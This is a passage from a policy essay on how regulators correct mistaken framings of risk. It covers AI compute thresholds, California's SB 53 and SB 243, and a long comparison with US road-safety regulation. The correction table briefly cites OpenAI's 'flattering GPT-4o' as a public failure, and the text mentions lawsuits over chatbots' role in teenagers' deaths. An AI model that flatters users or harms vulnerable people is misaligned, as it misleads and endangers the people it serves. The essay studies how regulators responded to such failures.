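The American figure is a small example of persistence. President Biden used 10²⁶ in an executive order in October 2023. California's legislators then put it into SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and into the less strict SB 53, after President Trump had revoked the order. Legislators had little to gain from choosing another number, since developers already knew this one.

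A threshold works well if more training computation reliably produces a more capable model. Reinforcement learning weakens that link because it can add a lot of capability with little computation. DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of chip time to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step and rivalled OpenAI's o1. That was about 5 per cent of the 2.79 million hours used to train V3. Both laws count such work by the developer, but V3 used only a third of the computation in the EU's threshold, so the total is still far below it.

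Another company could have done the same work on V3, whose weights are public. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than about a third of the original training computation. At 5 per cent, that company would have fallen well short. Developers have since used much more computation for reinforcement learning, which makes the amount of training computation a better guide than it was in early 2025, but improvements that need little computation remain a problem.

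The count of training computation excludes gains made outside training. A company can let a finished model think for longer, run many copies on one problem, or give it tools such as a web browser, and that computation happens while people use the model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a large one, so the small model can gain much of the large one's ability with far less computation of its own. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which included some distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

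Legislators have good reasons to use the measure anyway. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, and it spares small companies the paperwork. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk group because of its abilities or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in that group. From 2027, California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year. Mistakes also matter less here than in chip controls, because a misclassified model can still be sold.

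### Legal powers, timing and politics

The Italian evidence for an effect of framing is weaker than the table of chatbot safeguards suggests. The Garante recognised the emotional danger in 2023 but could act mainly through data law, so its legal mandate would explain the conditions it set for Replika equally well, even if nobody there had thought of the chatbot as a privacy problem.

The FTC is a better test of timing, since it can act on both privacy and harm to consumers. In July 2023 it asked OpenAI about the March data breach that had prompted the Italian ban, and about false statements ChatGPT had made about people. By September 2025 its main concern was the effect of chatbots on children. Its powers had not changed, but the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had been filed in the meantime. Italy had issued its Replika order a year before Setzer died.

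Politics influences how legislators describe a risk and which laws survive. Child safety unites officials who agree on little else, and the 42 attorneys general who opposed the Character.AI sale came from both parties. Most catastrophic-risk laws have come from states that Democrats control. In December 2025 the Trump administration called for federal legislation to override state AI laws but exempted child-safety protections. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) records that some state officials were already resisting federal attempts to override their laws. A legislator who knew about the child-safety exemption had a practical reason to describe a chatbot bill as child protection.

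Safeguards vary in strictness even when the framing stays the same. SB 1047 and SB 53 both began from catastrophic risk. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, while SB 53 requires neither. Illinois kept the same framing and restored the audit requirement.

The best control for these other influences is a comparison of two California laws, SB 53 and SB 243. The governor signed them two weeks apart, so the legislature, constitution and political moment were the same, and both probably apply to OpenAI. Companies send incident reports under SB 53 to the Office of Emergency Services and yearly figures under SB 243 to the Office of Suicide Prevention. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, SB 53 would not treat them as a catastrophe, because its definition requires a single incident. How each law describes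 the danger determines which harms officials hear about, and neither timing nor legal powers can explain that. The comparison is still imperfect, because the laws deal with different harms and would need somewhat different safeguards under any description.

Framing can therefore explain much of what officials examine and which office learns of it, but much less of how strict the rules are. It also seems to matter most in the first few years. The EU and California started from very different positions in 2021 but had adopted similar duties for the largest models by 2025, though the EU continued to treat internal use more lightly.

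## How framings found to be wrong have been corrected

Most of the AI cases are only a few years old, so nobody knows yet how well their corrections will last. American road safety has a longer record. For decades officials and manufacturers blamed road deaths mainly on drivers. In 1966 Congress began to regulate the design of cars as well, and there are now nearly sixty years of figures on what followed.

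### From bad drivers to unsafe cars

Before the 1960s, governments tried to reduce road deaths by building better roads and urging people to drive more carefully. Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021) describes how the car industry supported these efforts while making cars bigger and faster. Ford had advertised safety features in 1956, but that year's model sold poorly and manufacturers stopped promoting safety.

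In April 1959 two magazine articles disputed this approach. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, wrote that people already knew how to make vehicles safer. The lawyer Ralph Nader accused the industry of designing for style and cost, a charge he developed in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Nader accepted that drivers make mistakes, but he wanted "remedial engineering rather than reprimand". He told a Senate committee in February 1966 that a car should protect people even if the driver is drunk or looking out of the window, because engineers can improve a car but nobody can make every driver behave perfectly.

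The physician William Haddon gave the new framing a structure in *The Precrash, Crash, and Postcrash Parts of the Highway Safety Program* (1968), which divided the problem into what happens before, during and after a crash. A driver's drinking matters before the crash, the design of the car and the roadside matters during it, and ambulances and hospitals matter afterwards. A policy aimed only at drivers therefore misses most of the chances to save a life.

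A scandal helped turn these arguments into law. General Motors had hired private detectives to find material that would discredit Nader, and when this came out, its president had to apologise at a televised hearing. The House passed the final vehicle safety bill 365 to 0. President Johnson signed it in September 1966 and chose Haddon to run the new safety agencies.

### What the death rates show

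The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives 5.50 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 and 1.10 in 2011, a fall of 80 per cent in 45 years. But the rate had already fallen by 77 per cent, from 24.08 in 1921, over the previous 45 years, when the driver framing prevailed. The long-term trend therefore can't show that the law worked. The rate had risen from 4.92 to 5.50 in the five years before the law, and it was 1.19 in 2024.

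Better evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that grew out of the 1966 laws. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, tried to separate the effect of safer vehicles from everything else. NHTSA's analysts compared the crash records of vehicles built just before and just after manufacturers introduced each device. Kahane then combined the results. Suppose that 1,000 drivers without seat belts die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 equipment:

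- Steering columns that absorb energy cut deaths by 12.1 per cent, leaving 879.
- Lap-and-shoulder belts, if the drivers wear them, cut the remainder by 42 per cent, leaving 510.
- Airbags cut that number by another 25.3 per cent, leaving 381.

Kahane worked backwards from actual deaths in the same way to estimate how many more people would have died without the devices. The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles, including greater use of belts, cut the risk to 44 per cent of its earlier level, and everything else cut it to 43 per cent. Multiplied together, these leave 19 per cent of the original rate. The vehicle improvements saved an estimated 613,501 lives. NHTSA was assessing its own field of work, but the method attributes at least as much of the fall to other causes, such as better roads, better medicine and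 fewer young drivers.

The benefit came slowly because old cars stayed on the road. In 1975 the average vehicle was still more than 90 per cent as dangerous as in 1955. The only sudden improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws led millions of people to wear the belts their cars already had. The new framing had put car design first, but seat belts, one of its most effective devices, depended on people wearing them.

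The economist Sam Peltzman raised a stronger objection, that people who feel safer may take more risks, which could erase some of the safety gain and harm pedestrians. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found evidence consistent with some increase in risk-taking. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the study concluded that the new rules had not reduced total deaths.

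Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, replied that Peltzman had relied on unsuitable aggregate figures. When Robertson modelled cars and motorcycles separately and removed the misleading measures, the results indicated that regulation had saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. Kahane's method cannot show whether safer cars led to riskier driving, because it would count any extra crashes caused by overconfident drivers under "everything else". Peltzman was probably right that people respond to safer cars but overestimated how much.

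The driver framing also survived for drink-driving. Gusfield, in *The Culture of Public Problems*, examined how language, research and public ritual made drinking and driving a moral problem, with the drunk driver as the offender. Yet courts usually treated this "serious" offence lightly. Gusfield's account explains why a society might focus on the offender, but drunk drivers are still dangerous. The share of road deaths involving alcohol-impaired driving fell from over 40 per cent in 1984 to 31 per cent in 2012, and Kahane lists laws against drunk driving among the likely reasons for the lower death rate.

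### Hall's three orders of change

The political scientist Peter Hall has a scheme for judging how deep such a correction goes. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), he separated a policy's goals from its instruments and their settings. If the goal is to relieve poverty among old people, a pension is the instrument and the amount paid is the setting. Hall then sorted changes in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 into three orders.

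| Order | What changes | British example | Parallel in AI policy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The setting | Yearly changes to the budget | Turnitin flags less text | Adjustment |
| Second | The instrument | Cash limits on public spending, 1976 | Oral exams replace detector scores as evidence | Adjustment |
| Third | The goals, instruments and settings | Priority for inflation over unemployment after 1979 | A university stops policing open tasks and supervises others | Reframing |

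Hall found that adjustments do not automatically add up to a reframing. Civil servants made most of the adjustments, with little outside pressure. The 1979 reframing happened differently. Postwar governments had relied on the ideas of the economist John Maynard Keynes and managed spending and taxes to limit unemployment. These ideas could not explain why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Officials improvised one fix after another, and the failures damaged the Treasury's authority. Politicians, banks and newspapers joined the argument, and Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won an election with a rival theory, monetarism, which blamed inflation on the growth of the money supply.

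The new framing soon needed adjusting too. By 1985 the government had largely given up its strict money supply targets because they had proved unworkable, but it had not returned to Keynesian policies.

Hall's scheme fits AI policy imperfectly, because a description can change while the policy instruments stay the same. This happened with encryption in 1996 and with chip sales to China in January 2026.

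### Slow change under an unchanged law

Thelen's work with the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck covers changes that Hall's scheme can miss. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, distinguishes the speed of a change from its extent. Small steps can transform an institution over time, even one that an abrupt shock would leave much as it was. In 1897 an authoritarian German government passed a law on apprenticeships, partly to weaken the unions. Small revisions over a century turned the system into one in which business and unions cooperate.

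One way this happens is layering, as when Germany left the job protections of its core workers alone and added a new tier of low-wage "mini-jobs" beside them. Another is drift, in which the rules stay the same while circumstances change. German wage bargaining kept its formal structure but covered fewer workers as jobs moved into services. A plagiarism checker also drifts if it still searches for copied text after students have switched to chatbots.

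In the *Introduction* to a 2005 book, Streeck and Thelen warned that scholars tend to understate gradual change by treating every step as a minor adaptation. For example, a university that moves a few more assessments into supervised rooms each year might seem to be only adjusting its old system until most of its degrees depend on those rooms.

The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also changed gradually, but the change weakened the correction. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, describe how, in its early years, until 1974, the agency wrote standards that forced manufacturers to adopt new technology. Manufacturers challenged these standards in court and won damaging victories. The courts were much friendlier to recalls of defective vehicles, and by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing rules and was recalling vehicles instead.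 When it returned to rules, it mostly required devices that manufacturers were already fitting. The 1966 law was still in force, but the agency no longer used it as intended.

Mashaw and Harfst find no demonstrable effect of recalls on overall safety. Not everyone accepts their account of a decline in rulemaking. Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data did not support claims of a slowdown. Mashaw and Harfst reply that a broad count of rules is a poor measure of what one agency's rules achieve. Even uncontroversial rules can take a long time. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* cites an electric vehicle safety standard that NHTSA began in 1991 and issued in 2010.

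### How long corrections took and what set them off

The table compares the road case with the main AI and encryption cases. The time in brackets runs from the first clear documentation of the fault to when the people in charge adopted or announced a change.

| Risk and first framing | Fault documented | Safeguard changed | Trigger | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths as driver error, before 1960 | April 1959, magazine articles | September 1966 (7 years) | Scandal over General Motors' detectives | Campaigns and laws aimed at drivers |
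| Encryption as a munition, after 1945 | Summer 1996, National Research Council | January 2000 (3½ years) | Internet commerce and pressure from industry | Checks on government buyers, and weak keys in old software |
| Sexual deepfakes as images to remove, 2019 | Early 2026, Grok | By June 2026 (about 5 months) | Scandal | Deadlines for removal |
| Deepfakes as fake speeches on video, January 2020 | January 2020, outside experts | April 2024 (4¼ years) | Oversight Board ruling | Labels that depend on AI origin |
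| AI as a product with one purpose (EU), April 2021 | Late 2021, Council of the EU | December 2023 (2 years) | Legislators' own review, then ChatGPT | The product rules |
| AI chips as a danger in training, October 2022 | Late 2022, Nvidia's A800 | October 2023 (about 1 year) | Chips designed to fit the limits | The processing score and the concern with training |
| AI use as cheating (University of New England), 2023 | November 2023, report for the regulator | February 2026 (2¼ years) | The regulator's requirements | Text matching |
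| AI use as cheating (Washington State), 2023 | 2023 to 2025, hearing results | February 2026 (start unclear) | Contract renewal, after disputed accusations | Text matching and hearings |
| AI in exams as something to ban (Denmark), early 2023 | No clear date | By early 2024 | Talks between universities, and outside pressure | Rules on when and how students may use AI |
| AI danger as extreme ability (OpenAI), December 2023 | April 2025, the flattering GPT-4o | October 2025 (6 months) | Public failure | The framework's three risk categories |

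Eight of the ten corrections have clear enough dates to measure, and four of those eight took more than two years. These durations depend on the starting date chosen. The seven years for road safety may be too many, because the count starts from a magazine article, which is weaker evidence than an expert panel's report. However, the table includes only framings that were corrected, which makes corrections look quicker than they usually are.

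Scandals and public failures are the most common trigger for correcting a framing, and the two quickest corrections each followed one. To prompt a correction, a scandal or failure needs to include an episode that journalists can describe and the public can understand. The 1959 articles made much the same case against car makers as Nader's testimony, but they had no episode like General Motors' hiring of detectives to investigate him.

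Outside bodies matter almost as much, though they depend on a case reaching them. Meta announced its change two months after the Oversight Board's ruling, while the encryption panel's advice did not have as quick an effect. But the Board could not rule on the Biden clip until a user appealed, more than three years after experts criticised the rule.

Courts did not trigger any of these corrections. The rulings on Adelphi and on OpenAI's Italian fine were both based on procedure, and in car safety the courts helped to undo a correction.

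### Sunset clauses, reviews and incident reports

Legislators can try to force reconsideration of a rule by adding a sunset clause, which makes the rule expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. In one case, the 1996 permission for 56-bit encryption had a two-year limit, and its end coincided with a real reconsideration, though industry pressure would also explain the reconsideration.

Renewal can also become a formality. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date requires supporters to act to keep a rule, but it does not make it easier to replace what people have built around that rule. By that date, some of those people may have jobs that depend on renewal. The end of Washington State's detector contract was effective partly because dropping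 the AI score cost the university nothing.

There is better evidence for scheduled reviews. NHTSA has evaluated its vehicle standards since 1975, and Kahane counts 82 evaluations. Some findings were unwelcome. The agency's side-impact tests and roof-strength standard apply to both cars and light trucks, but the evaluations found that they saved lives only in cars. These reviews need years of crash data. By 2002 some new cars had electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, but the agency could not yet evaluate it when it published its 2004 estimate.

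These reviews test how well a safeguard serves its existing purpose. About 99 per cent of the lives saved in Kahane's total are those of people inside cars and light trucks, because most of the standards exist to protect them. Evaluators can find that a door beam does little for the driver without asking what the vehicle does to a pedestrian. Officials could likewise use California's yearly reviews of its frontier-model definitions to consider whether 10²⁶ operations is the right threshold, without asking whether computation is the right measure.

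Outside reviewers can ask the wider question, but someone has to act on the answer. Saylor reports in *The Road to Transportation Justice* that two federal oversight bodies, the Government Accountability Office and the National Transportation Safety Board, criticised NHTSA's inaction on pedestrian deaths and got almost no response. Meta responded to its Oversight Board in 2024, when the advice let it remove less content, but was slower in 2026, when the advice would have meant more work. These cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the influence of a reviewer without power depends on whether its advice suits the organisation under review.

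Incident reports are most useful for correcting a framing when the definition of an incident does not depend on that framing. Since 1975 a federal register has recorded every fatal crash in the United States, whoever died and whatever the cause, so researchers could see deaths that the safety standards did not address. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts only incidents that fit its description of catastrophe. A register that recorded serious harms first and sorted them by cause later would be more likely to expose a wrong framing, although it would also collect many cases in which AI played no real part.

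### Who decides that a framing was wrong

Like Schön and Rein, Hall doubted that evidence alone could settle a dispute between framings. In Hall's account, the outcome depends on who has authority. Most British economists were still Keynesians when monetarism became British policy. The Conservatives adopted it partly because it suited their existing views on public spending and trade unions. They probably won in 1979 more because of the previous government's failures than because of the theory's appeal.

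In AI policy, the authority that can correct a framing is often the organisation that made the first decision, as at Washington State and Meta. The American government changed how it described chip sales to China without showing that the earlier fear was mistaken, so the change may be a reframing but can't yet be called a correction.

The road-safety record partly answers Hall. If careless drivers were the whole problem, safer cars would make little difference for the same drivers, but NHTSA's comparisons of vehicles built just before and after a safety change show a large difference. Peltzman, in his version of the driver framing, also predicted that risk-taking would cancel the gains, which other researchers could test. So evidence can discredit a framing that implies a remedy will not work, if the remedy then works.

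A similar test is possible for universities. If the essay task is the problem, students who pass even a very accurate detector should still do much worse when they have to explain their work in person. Such a test is harder for chips, because the dispute is partly over what the United States should want from China.

### When the correction has its own blind spot

The 1966 law corrected one framing but introduced another, which treated safety as something a manufacturer owes to the person who buys the car. Saylor, then a law student, argues that this consumer-protection view kept regulators from dealing with the danger that large vehicles pose to everyone else. NHTSA's researchers had identified the hazards by the mid-1970s, but the agency repeatedly started work on rules and then abandoned them.

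The US government treated two dangers of sport utility vehicles differently. At a Senate hearing in 2003, witnesses said that rollovers, which mostly killed the people inside, and collisions that crushed smaller cars each killed about 2,000 people a year. Congress ordered a rule on rollovers in 2005, and NHTSA required stability control on all new vehicles by 2011. For collisions with smaller cars, the agency accepted a voluntary agreement with manufacturers. In 2016 a pickup was still 158 per cent more likely than a car to kill the people in a car it hit.

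Dividing Kahane's figures by FHWA's suggests that people outside cars and light trucks made up about 23 per cent of road deaths in 1960 and 36 per cent in 2012. The figures are not perfectly comparable, and this group includes motorcyclists and truck drivers as well as pedestrians. Much of the increase also came from cars becoming safer for the people inside them. But Saylor reports that pedestrian deaths then rose to over 6,500 in 2019, more than 50 per cent above their level a decade earlier.

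Peltzman had suggested in 1975 that protecting people in cars would harm those outside, because drivers would take more risks. But the harm Saylor describes comes mainly from the weight and shape of the vehicles. Buyers chose these vehicles partly because they felt safer inside, so a framing built around the buyer would leave out the harm to people outside.

Some corrections to how AI risks were framed may have had similar side effects. Possible examples are the risk scores in the Character.AI sale and the end of removal as a remedy when Meta widened its deepfake rule.
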